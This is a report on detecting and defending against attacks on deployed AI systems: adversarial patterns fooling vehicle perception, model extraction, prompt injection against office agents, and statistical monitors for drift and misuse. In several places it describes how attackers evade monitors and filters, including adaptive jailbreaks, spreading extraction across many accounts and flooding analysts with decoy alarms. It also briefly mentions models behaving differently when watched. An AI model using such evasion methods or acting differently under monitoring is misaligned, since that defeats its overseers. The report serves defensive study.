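University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reported in September that a team led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two Japanese universities, had found multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models vulnerable to such patterns. In one test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned surface to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as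 braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test facility.

To defend against the attack, the researchers changed the conventional software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a false match, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. These defences would be useful even without an attacker, because ordinary fences can cause the same error. The announcement includes no distances, speeds or success rates, so it is hard to judge how serious the danger is.

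In an earlier experiment, *DoubleStar* (2021) used projectors 9 metres from a stereo camera to create a false object at close range. In *DepthVanish* (2025), also earlier, a small patch with a plain repeated pattern hardly worked, as the system estimated its distance as 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. More elaborate striped patches deceived stereo systems, including a commercial depth camera. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, so the details of the pattern and the camera evidently matter a great deal.

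For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers mounted cameras on a ground vehicle, at about the height of cameras on an SUV, and drove it towards two patches, stopping 2 metres away. Each test produced about 144 pairs of images. The researchers had no laser range-finder, so they also estimated the true distances from the images. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested a camouflage texture in simulation and on real stereo images. When the researchers ran the attack against a complete set of driving software, the software missed obstacles and planned faulty routes.

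DARPA's *SABER*, a 2025 description of the US military research agency's programme for attacking military AI under realistic conditions, judged that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". It noted that earlier tests had taken place under far more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield. The Florida experiment was not such a demonstration, because the researchers controlled the site. An armed force that had carried out or suffered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

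The stereo results also apply only indirectly to System A. They matter for a drone that uses two cameras to avoid obstacles, but they don't show that stripes would stop its recogniser from identifying a truck.

### What a planner can infer about likelihood

A planner can't work out from published cases how often a system such as System B will be attacked. An attack enters the public record only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack and publishes it. Suppose five attacks of one kind become public in a year. If victims notice half of all such attacks and publish half of the ones they notice, there were about 20. If they notice one in ten and publish one in ten of those, there were about 500. Nobody has good estimates of either fraction, and both surely differ between kinds of attack.

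Some attacks are much easier to notice than others. Cline's intruder published a release that anyone could inspect, and extraction on a useful scale leaves millions of requests in the developer's logs. But a recogniser raises no alarm when it misses a vehicle, and a theft through a flaw like ShadowLeak might leave the customer nothing to find. "No known exploitation" is therefore more reassuring when the attack would have left evidence where someone was looking.

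*Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that between July and November the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services, each with a unique web address and a planted credential. Third parties opened some of the addresses and used some of the credentials. An ordinary customer, whose prompts contain no such bait, would probably not have noticed the same intrusion.

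Companies' incentives affect which attacks become public. Anthropic argued in its February account that extraction strengthens the case for US export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. That gave the company a reason to publish, though it doesn't make its figures wrong. A firm whose assistant has leaked a client's files has a reason to keep quiet, unless the law requires it to report.

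Counts can also overstate the number of attacks. The agencies' advisory, Anthropic's disclosures and OpenAI's disclosure name some of the same companies and may describe some of the same activity, so adding them together could count it twice. ATLAS had accepted 31 case studies by mid-2025, according to Trend Micro, and 42 by that November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. This growth partly reflects how many people submit cases, and the catalogue includes exercises. No one publishes the number of AI systems in service, so planners can't turn a count of victims into a rate.

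The cases are more useful as evidence of what attackers can do and how quickly. Anyone who runs a commercial model worth copying should expect extraction, and the attackers may change target within a day. Anyone whose agent reads text from strangers should assume that some of it will contain instructions. The Cline case suggests that developers need to answer a private report of a flaw within days, since an attacker may already be testing the flaw. There is almost no public record of attacks relevant to System A, so its planners have to judge the likelihood of an attack from what a particular opponent would gain by hiding a vehicle and how easily that opponent could experiment on a similar recogniser.

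## Which signals can reveal an attack while the system runs?

No single measurement reveals every attack. A painted truck changes the images that reach System A, the drone's vehicle recogniser, but doesn't affect its login records. An intruder who swaps the model file may leave suspicious login records while the images stay normal. Operators therefore combine five kinds of signal: unusual inputs, worsening results, patterns of queries, changes in an agent's actions, and security logs together with records of where data came from. They must compare each signal with something they trust, such as last spring's images or a list of permitted accounts. If the attack has already affected that reference, the comparison may not reveal it.

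### Unusual inputs

A monitor can compare a batch of new inputs with a reference batch from a period that the operator believes was clean. Software first turns each image or message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. A two-sample test then measures whether the two batches could plausibly have come from the same source. One widely used test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

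MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two different items from the reference batch, y and y′ are two different items from the new batch, and k measures how similar two items are. A common choice is k = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two items' embeddings and σ sets how close they must be to count as similar. Identical items score 1 and distant ones score almost 0.

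If both batches come from the same source, items are about as similar across batches as within them, and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference batch, 0.70 within the new batch and 0.55 between them. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20.

Two harmless batches never match exactly, so the monitor also needs a threshold. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) set one without examples of attacks. They repeatedly drew two batches from past harmless traffic, computed MMD² for each pair, and chose the value that 95% of the results fell below.

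The maximum mean discrepancy test has a mixed record of detecting deceptive inputs. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), a sample of 50 such inputs was enough to detect them reliably in most cases, though one subtler attack method required at least 100. Other researchers then found that the test could fail to distinguish deceptive inputs from natural ones. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Gao, Liu and colleagues traced these failures to how people had applied the test. The similarity measure was too simple, nobody had tuned the test for sensitivity, and the calculation assumed that the deceptive inputs were independent of one another. The test worked once they had corrected all three problems.

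The 2017 samples consisted entirely of deceptive inputs, which made detection easier. If an opponent treats one vehicle in a hundred, a batch of 50 vehicles will usually contain no treated vehicles. MMD is therefore better at revealing widespread changes, such as new camouflage across a whole region or interference on the data link, than at revealing a few well-chosen deceptions. It works without the correct answers, but it needs enough inputs and a reference sample that covers the same season and time of day.

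Two sensors that measure the same thing in different ways provide another check. The monitor divides the difference between their readings, a and b, by the difference it would expect from ordinary error:

r = |a − b| / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)

The two σ values are the sensors' typical errors. If the errors are independent and follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, r rarely exceeds 3. For example, a striped pattern might make a stereo camera place a car at 7.5 metres when it is 10 metres away. If a laser range-finder measures 10 metres, and the typical errors are 0.3 metres for the camera and 0.1 metres for the laser, r is about 8. System A could make a similar comparison if the drone carried a thermal camera, since paint that confuses the recogniser may do little to hide a warm engine.

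The comparison requires both sensors to observe the same place at the same moment. A large r doesn't show which sensor is wrong, and the check fails if the attacker deceives both. Hatami and colleagues warn that generative AI can now fabricate physically consistent thermal readings and laser scans. Some checks are also too slow. Recordings often pick up a faint trace of the electricity grid's frequency, which can confirm when and where they were made, but the analysis needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, while a protective relay in a power grid works on a 4-millisecond cycle.

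### Worsening results

Unusual inputs may be harmless. *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of systems that moderate abusive comments, points out that inputs and predictions can both drift without any loss of performance. A model can also get worse while its inputs stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. A two-sample test on the inputs can detect feature drift, but detecting concept drift requires a test on the model's errors. Poisoned retraining changes the model but not the scenes below the drone or the right names for the vehicles in them, so operators have to look for it in the model's errors too.

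System A already produces a record of errors, because analysts confirm or correct what the model has marked. Suppose they normally correct 2.0% of detections. An alarm set to go off at 5% on any one day would miss a lasting rise to 3.5%. The cumulative-sum rule, a standard method from factory quality control, adds up small excesses from day to day:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − k)

In this formula, x(t) is the percentage of detections that analysts correct on day t, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of days with few corrections can't offset later days with many. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold, h. With k at 0.5 percentage points and h at 3, poisoning that raises corrections to 3.5% adds 3.5 − 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.0 point a day to S.

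| Day | Corrections | Added that day | S | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 | No |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | No |
| 3 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 3.0 | No, because S must exceed 3 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 1.0 | 4.0 | Yes |

Real corrections vary by chance, so the alarm could come somewhat earlier or later. With 1,000 detections a day and a true rate of 2.0%, the measured daily rate has a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points.

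If poisoning raises corrections only to 2.4%, each day contributes 2.4 − 2.0 − 0.5 = −0.1, so apart from chance variation, S stays at zero and the alarm never goes off. At 1,000 detections a day, that allows four extra errors daily, or nearly 1,500 a year. A smaller k would catch them but cause more false alarms. The baseline also needs protection, because if staff reset it every month to the latest correction rate, an attacker could add 0.3 points a month and reach 5.6% within a year without exceeding the allowance.

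Corrections mainly reveal false detections and wrong names, because analysts may never see the images in which the model missed a vehicle. Reference inputs with known answers can reveal some of these misses. System A's operators could photograph their own vehicles from the air, record what was there, and run the images through every monthly update.

Suppose the set has 40 images of each of ten vehicle types, and the model normally finds 38 of each 40. If a poisoned update finds only 2 of the 40 images of one type, the overall rate drops from 95% to 86%, and the count for that type makes the fault obvious. The operators have to keep these images secret and out of the training data, or an attacker could make sure the model still gets them right. Like any test, this one can miss hidden triggers. The National Academies committee therefore recommended performance monitors to detect attacks meant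 to degrade a model generally, but for backdoors it relied more on keeping the attacker away from the data.

### Query patterns that suggest extraction

Extraction is easier to recognise across many queries than in a single query. Besides the near-identical prompts that helped reveal the campaigns against Claude, Anthropic lists two signs: a huge volume of requests in a few narrow areas, and content of the kind most useful for training another model.

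Many older detectors analyze one account at a time. PRADA, from 2019, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow the bell curve that its designers found in normal use of image classifiers. When Liu and colleagues applied the original method to text, it flagged 51.6% of harmless query streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so its alarms did not help distinguish attackers from harmless users.

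Liu and colleagues applied MMD to whole windows of traffic instead. They mixed harmless queries with queries from four families of extraction attack, in windows of 1,500. The test flagged every window in which the attacker had sent at least a quarter of the queries. It flagged 93.7% of windows when the attacker's share was 10% and 59.0% when it was 5%, with false alarms on 0.3% of harmless windows. In a separate trial at the 5% share, reducing the window from 1,500 queries to 100 cut detection from 74.4% to 1.2%. System B, the office assistant, receives 1,500 requests in about 43 minutes, so it would have enough traffic for the larger window.

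A clean reference would be harder to obtain. When the attacker's queries made up 5% of the window, the detection rate fell from 59.7% with a clean reference to 31.0% with a reference that contained 1% attack queries. It fell to 0.3% when the reference contained 5%, because the reference and the window then had the same mixture. Clean traffic then looked abnormal and set off most of the alarms.

An attacker can spread the work over thousands of accounts so that none stands out. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used a monitor that looks for groups of accounts that change together. It summarises the subjects of each account's queries for a week and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. It then searches for a group of accounts that deviate in the same direction and compares that group's score with those of the most distinctive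 groups in past weeks.

Khilar hid 50 attacking accounts in real chat traffic and reserved 17 weeks of data for a final test. In that test, the monitor caught campaigns that used prompts from ready-made datasets in 86% to 100% of weeks. Detectors that judged accounts one at a time had caught essentially none in the earlier trials. But the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of each test population, and they would be only 0.05% of 100,000 customers. When attackers made up 2.5% or less of the population, Khilar found no detector that was sensitive and rarely raised false alarms. A campaign that passes on real customers' requests may escape any monitor that has access only to the queries.

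A small difference between scores in normal weeks and scores during an attack can still reveal the attack if it lasts long enough. Khilar shows that, if weekly scores are independent, the best possible test takes on average about ln(1/α)/D weeks to detect a campaign, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator accepts and D measures how far the scores in a campaign week differ from those in a normal one. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks, and if the attacker halves D, it takes about eighteen. The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July lasted about four weeks, which is shorter than either detection time.

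These methods need the text of every query and a long history of clean traffic. Comparing accounts also requires identifiers that stay the same from week to week. These methods don't help much with System A, which outsiders cannot query.

### An agent's actions

An agent such as System B leaves a record of the tools it uses. Its operators can count how often it calls each tool, turn the counts into shares, and compare them with the shares during a trusted period. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

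JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

P is the baseline share of each tool, Q is the current share, M is the average of the two, and Σ sums the results for all the tools. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no tool in common. Suppose System B's calls have changed as follows.

| Tool | Baseline (P) | This week (Q) | Average (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
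| Read e-mail | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Search files | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Use the calendar | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| Send messages | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The divergence is about 0.014, and its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, is about 0.12. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) repeatedly drew two separate sets of 25 task records from the same agent and found typical distances of 0.060 to 0.069. Distances between different agents ranged from 0.149 to 0.244. System B's change is about twice the normal variation in those small samples. Over a week of 350,000 requests, chance alone should produce a much smaller distance, so 0.12 would deserve an investigation. The cause might be harmless, such as the accounts department searching for invoices at the end of the quarter.

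This measure can reveal changes that permission rules miss. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves that an agent's mix of actions can move far from its baseline without any forbidden action, so a system that only enforces rules would not respond. For example, an injected instruction could make System B search more files and send more messages with tools it is allowed to use. If enough e-mails carry the instruction, the shares of these actions will change.

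One successful attack by e-mail among 350,000 requests won't visibly change aggregate statistics, so a monitor has to examine individual sessions to catch it. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) uses features such as the number of steps, the variety of tools and the share of calls that write or change something. If a request to summarise a message led to a file search and an outgoing e-mail, the session would stand out on all three.

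Single sessions also vary more. *AgentMark* (2026) repeated the same tasks and measured the divergence between an agent's distributions of possible actions. The divergence was only 0.07 to 0.08 at the first step, but over whole tasks it rose to 0.18 in a test of tool use and 0.46 in a simulated household, because small early differences led to different actions later. A baseline for single sessions therefore has to allow for more variation.

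Tool counts also leave out the content of each call. If an attacker changes the recipient of a message that System B was already going to send, the counts stay the same. More detailed detectors need more data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) describes two. One compares each run with labelled templates for its type of task. The other, MindGuard, examines which parts of the text influenced the model's decision. MindGuard detected poisoned tools with an average precision of 94% to 99%, but it requires access to the model's internal calculations, and customers who rent a model through a supplier's interface usually don't have that access.

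After an attacker corrupts an agent's memory, the agent may not act unusually until much later. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of defences for agents, found little research on detecting abnormal memory use. Richard and colleagues expect operators to update an agent's behavioural baseline while it is in service, but the new baseline could then include the effects of an unnoticed attack.

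### Security logs and records of origin

Ordinary logs show who signed in, which programs ran, which files changed and what data left the network. A monitor can check each entry against a rule, such as a list of accounts allowed to open the training data, or check whether the number of events is unusual. It can also compute a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the approved version. These checks can reveal a stolen password, a replaced model or an insider who changes hundreds of labels in one night. They need complete logs that an intruder cannot edit.

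Records of origin, or provenance, make the logs more useful for AI. For every image in System A's retraining data, the record should give the flight, camera, time and place, the analyst who approved the label, and the model versions trained on it. The developers can then count errors by source. If most of the new mistakes involve vehicles photographed in one valley, or labels from one analyst, they can investigate that source first. Hatami and colleagues describe a standard for cryptographically binding an image's origin and editing history to the file, so that later tampering can be detected.

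*Agent-Sentry* (2026) applies the same idea to agents. For each value in a tool call, it records whether the value came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. Suppose an employee asks System B to summarise an e-mail, and the assistant tries to send a file to an address that appeared only in that e-mail. The record makes this single attempt suspicious, even though the day's tool counts look normal. But the assistant can legitimately use an address from a message, such as when an employee asks it to reply there. Agent-Sentry passes unclear cases to a second language model, which compares the proposed action with the user's request.

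Content from a valid origin can still be deceptive, and intermediaries can remove information that the defender needs. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that Chinese companies reached American models through remote cloud providers and resellers that automatically scramble user metadata. The model developer may then have a complete log of requests but be unable to tell which customers sent them.

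### Telling an attack from drift

An alarm from any of these monitors shows that something differs from the reference. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of current practice, warns that detecting drift does not establish its cause or consequences. It also distinguishes hypothesis tests, which assess whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, from distances such as Jensen-Shannon, which measure how large the difference is. With enough data, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

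Operators can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. Suppose System A's corrections rise from 2.0% in May to 3.5% in June, after the monthly retraining. The developers can run both versions of the model on both months' images and ask analysts to check all four sets of results.

| Model and images | Corrections if retraining caused the rise | Corrections if new inputs caused it |
|---|---|---|
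| May model, May images | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| May model, June images | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| June model, May images | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| June model, June images | 3.5% | 3.5% |

Real results will be less clear, and neither pattern proves an attack. Retraining can go wrong because an attacker poisoned the images or because an analyst accidentally mislabelled a batch. New inputs may look different because of deceptive paint or early snow.

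The next step is to find out where the errors are. Snow should affect most vehicles in the snowy area, and a dirty lens should affect every image from one drone. An opponent has reason to hide particular vehicles on particular routes, so errors that cluster there are more suspicious. Errors that move to a new vehicle type soon after the developers fix those on the old type are also more suspicious. But errors can also cluster on militarily important vehicles without any attempt at deception, for example if the opponent's army buys a model of truck that is new to the recogniser.

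Attack and drift can also occur together. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) tested a monitor that raises an alert when a recording looks unfamiliar to a fake-speech detector. Fakes caused only some of the alerts, because the genuine recordings had drifted too. An operator who treated every alert as an attack would have mistaken genuine recordings for fakes.

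Sometimes no analysis of the signal can separate the causes. In Khilar's experiments, harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as extraction did. A customer comparing models before buying one would run this kind of test. Khilar also shows that if a harmless group that behaves just like the attackers appears in a fraction π of weeks, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of α can catch the attackers in at most α/π of weeks. With harmless look-alikes in one week out of five and a permitted false-alarm rate of 1%, no monitor can catch the attackers in more than 5% of weeks. The same reasoning applies to fog and camouflage if they leave the same trace in the only signal the operator collects.

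Evidence from outside the system can help identify the cause. Someone can inspect the lens, check the weather records, send a second drone with a thermal camera or visit the place where the vehicle should have been. For extraction, payment details and network addresses can connect accounts whose queries alone are not proof of an attack. When Khilar assumed that such details had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, the monitor could use them to find 96% to 100% of all the accounts. However, this trial used thresholds and a known campaign size that a real operator would not have. Without outside evidence, the operator may have to decide what to do before knowing the cause.

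### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects practitioners' accounts of these difficulties. The report, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, chat logs and shared documents and are only nearly verbatim. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme into six categories of monitoring.

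This method is good for finding out what practitioners struggle with. It can't establish how common each problem is or how many attacks monitors miss, and the report doesn't claim otherwise. The literature search ended in June 2025, before Cline's compromised release and the large extraction campaigns became public. The report concentrates on generative AI, so it applies more directly to System B than to System A.

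Rao and colleagues identified only one barrier specific to security monitoring, the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour. They define this as a model behaving differently when it knows it is being monitored, which is a separate problem from an outsider's attack. They list many other difficulties that affect security, such as unclear procedures for reporting incidents, among those common to all kinds of monitoring. A larger share of the papers than of the workshop comments dealt with security.

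The report puts two of the most important problems for detecting attacks under other headings. The first is fragmented logs, which it lists as a barrier to operational monitoring, the monitoring of infrastructure. In System B, the mail server, the file search and the model's supplier may each keep a separate log. Unless all three record the same request number, an investigator can't easily connect an incoming e-mail with the file search and outgoing message that followed. The second problem, described in one paper in the review, is that communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every agent in a large system at the same instant. If an organisation gives operations and security to separate teams, the security team might not have the records it needs.

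Missing ground truth, the lack of reliable correct answers, appears under functionality, along with the difficulty of detecting drift. Participants complained of a shortage of good reference data, and Rao and colleagues cite a paper that describes correct labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". For System A, getting correct labels may mean sending someone to look at a field in hostile territory. For System B, there may be no single correct summary of an e-mail, so two careful reviewers can disagree about whether the assistant has made a mistake.

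## How far can the alarms be trusted?

If attacks are rare, most alarms will be false, even from a good monitor. An attacker who studies the monitor can usually find a way past it. Monitoring is still worthwhile, but an operator has to plan for both problems when hiring people to check alarms, setting thresholds and deciding whether to add a second monitor.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose that 5 of the 50,000 requests that System B, the office assistant, handles each day are attacks. Its monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. On an average day it catches 4.5 attacks and raises about 50 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. The general formula is:

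share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of requests that are attacks, d is the share of attacks that the monitor catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Raising d from 90% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are real attacks only from 8% to 9%. Cutting f from 0.1% to 0.01% would increase it to about 47%, because the monitor would then flag only 5 harmless requests a day.

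The base-rate fallacy is to judge an alarm by the monitor's accuracy alone and forget how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this idea to detectors of computer break-ins and concludes that their false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance.

The figure of 5 attacks a day is invented, and a real operator wouldn't know the true number. With 50 attacks a day, 47% of the original monitor's alarms would be real. With one attack every two days, fewer than 1% would be. If few alarms turn out to be real one month, the monitor may have got worse or there may have been fewer attacks.

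The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the number of attacks, but measuring it takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.01%, a test on 10,000 harmless requests would produce one false alarm on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. The test data also have to resemble the real traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set several detectors to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions and found that the rate differed on other collections of harmless text. System B's operator should therefore measure false alarms on the organisation's own e-mail.

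### Staff and thresholds

A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose System B's monitor, with a stricter threshold, catches 70% of attacks and flags 0.01% of harmless requests, and an analyst takes 15 minutes to check each alarm.

| Per day | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Attacks missed | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| False alarms | 50 | 5 |
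| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 41% |
| Analysts' time | 13.6 hours | 2.1 hours |

The sensitive setting catches one more attack a day and takes 11.5 more hours of work. It is worth the money if missing an attack costs more than those extra hours, which is likely if the attack sends out a client's files and unlikely if it only spoils a summary. This calculation assumes that analysts check every alarm equally carefully, but when 11 of every 12 alarms are false, some analysts will start closing them unread.

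*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in ordinary computer security. Acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. The paper proposes rules for how long to wait before acting on a signal.

Another option is to rank the alarms. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation after responding and scores its priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. On System B's traffic, that rate would mean 500 false alarms a day, or 125 hours of checking, so analysts could read only the alarms at the top of the list. The two detection figures measure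 agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries diverted to a less capable model, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. A false alarm therefore gave the user a weaker answer instead of none. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules and cut these diversions by about 85%.

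Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests it deliberately blocks to let fewer dangerous ones through. It chose a wider margin for cybersecurity on the later Fable 5.1 because that model was more capable, yet it reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed dangerous requests, while moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

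### Attackers who adapt

These calculations assume that the monitor catches the same share of attacks in service as it did in testing, but an adaptive attacker designs attacks to evade that monitor.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods, from seven papers, for detecting images that an attacker had altered to deceive a classifier. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten when they designed attacks for each detector.

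Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason to expect such results. Suppose a system accepts all clean images and labels them correctly. If an attacker changes an image by any amount up to a distance ε, the system either still labels it correctly or rejects it. Anyone who has this system can, in principle, build a classifier that labels every image correctly after changes of up to ε/2, without rejecting any:

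1. Take the altered image and search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
2. The search must succeed, because the clean original is within that distance.
3. Return the label of the accepted image. That image is within ε of the original, so the system would have rejected it if the label were wrong.

The search would take far too long to run, but the proof is useful for checking claims about detectors. Researchers have found it very hard to build robust classifiers, so anyone who reports a robust detector is in effect claiming to have solved a problem nearly as hard. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which suggests that their tests were too easy. The proof covers changes of limited size and doesn't transfer directly to e-mail, where an attacker can rewrite the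 whole message.

The most thorough comparison for language models had a similar outcome. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). They used three kinds of automated attack and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. Against most of the defences, the attacker eventually succeeded in more than 90% of test cases. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported success rates near zero.

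Two defences that change how a model's instructions are presented let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors, the kind of monitor that System B might use. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks had no obvious sign of malice, so the detectors could have caught them only by flagging many more harmless messages.

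The automated attacks on the detectors received the detector's score after every attempt, which a stranger writing to System B would usually not see. But the human participants succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information. On a subset of cases that both attempted, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the 500 participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time, though a single attacker would presumably do worse than the group.

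Models have since become much harder for people to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that attacks collected in a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether the problem was solved, the team at Google DeepMind built 100 test scenarios in which an agent used tools for a user. In each, the attacker tried to make the agent call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. The call was usually harmless in itself, so the test measured whether the model followed a stranger's instructions, not whether it recognised danger.

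A group of cooperating AI agents then searched for text that would mislead the target models. With the strongest attacking models, the agents reliably misled even targets that had seemed robust in earlier tests. All the targets became markedly less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. Test results therefore also go out of date as attacking models improve.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the protections that normally surround the Gemini models, so their experiment doesn't show how often such attacks would get past a complete product. There is less evidence about monitors that check an agent's actions instead of its text. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* treated it as an open question whether such monitors would withstand a strong attacker who knew their rules.

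An attacker can also exploit false alarms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that adaptive attacks could push detection rates close to zero, and that harmless prompts that looked malicious raised the false-alarm rate. Someone who sent System B a few hundred such prompts could keep the analysts busy all day before sending the real attack.

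### The best deployed filters

The strongest results for a deployed filter come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These separate models check what users ask and what Claude answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

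In the first human test, Anthropic challenged outsiders to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later put the total at over 3,700 hours, with one fully successful method. Anthropic reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. On System B's traffic, that would be about 190 more wrongly refused requests a day.

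*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a rebuilt version of the older design with three successors. Participants attacked each one by trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
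|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks of input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, the cheaper one first | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final design | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design takes little compute because its first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. On System B's traffic, the larger classifier would examine 2,750 requests a day and the system would refuse 25, without any work for an analyst.

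Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk flaw, which took them 30 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this test meant a method that got the model to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But one flaw is too few to show that the final design is stronger than the others. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 flaws on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The final design also refused slightly more traffic than the two designs before it. The reduction in cost is much better established than the improvement in security.

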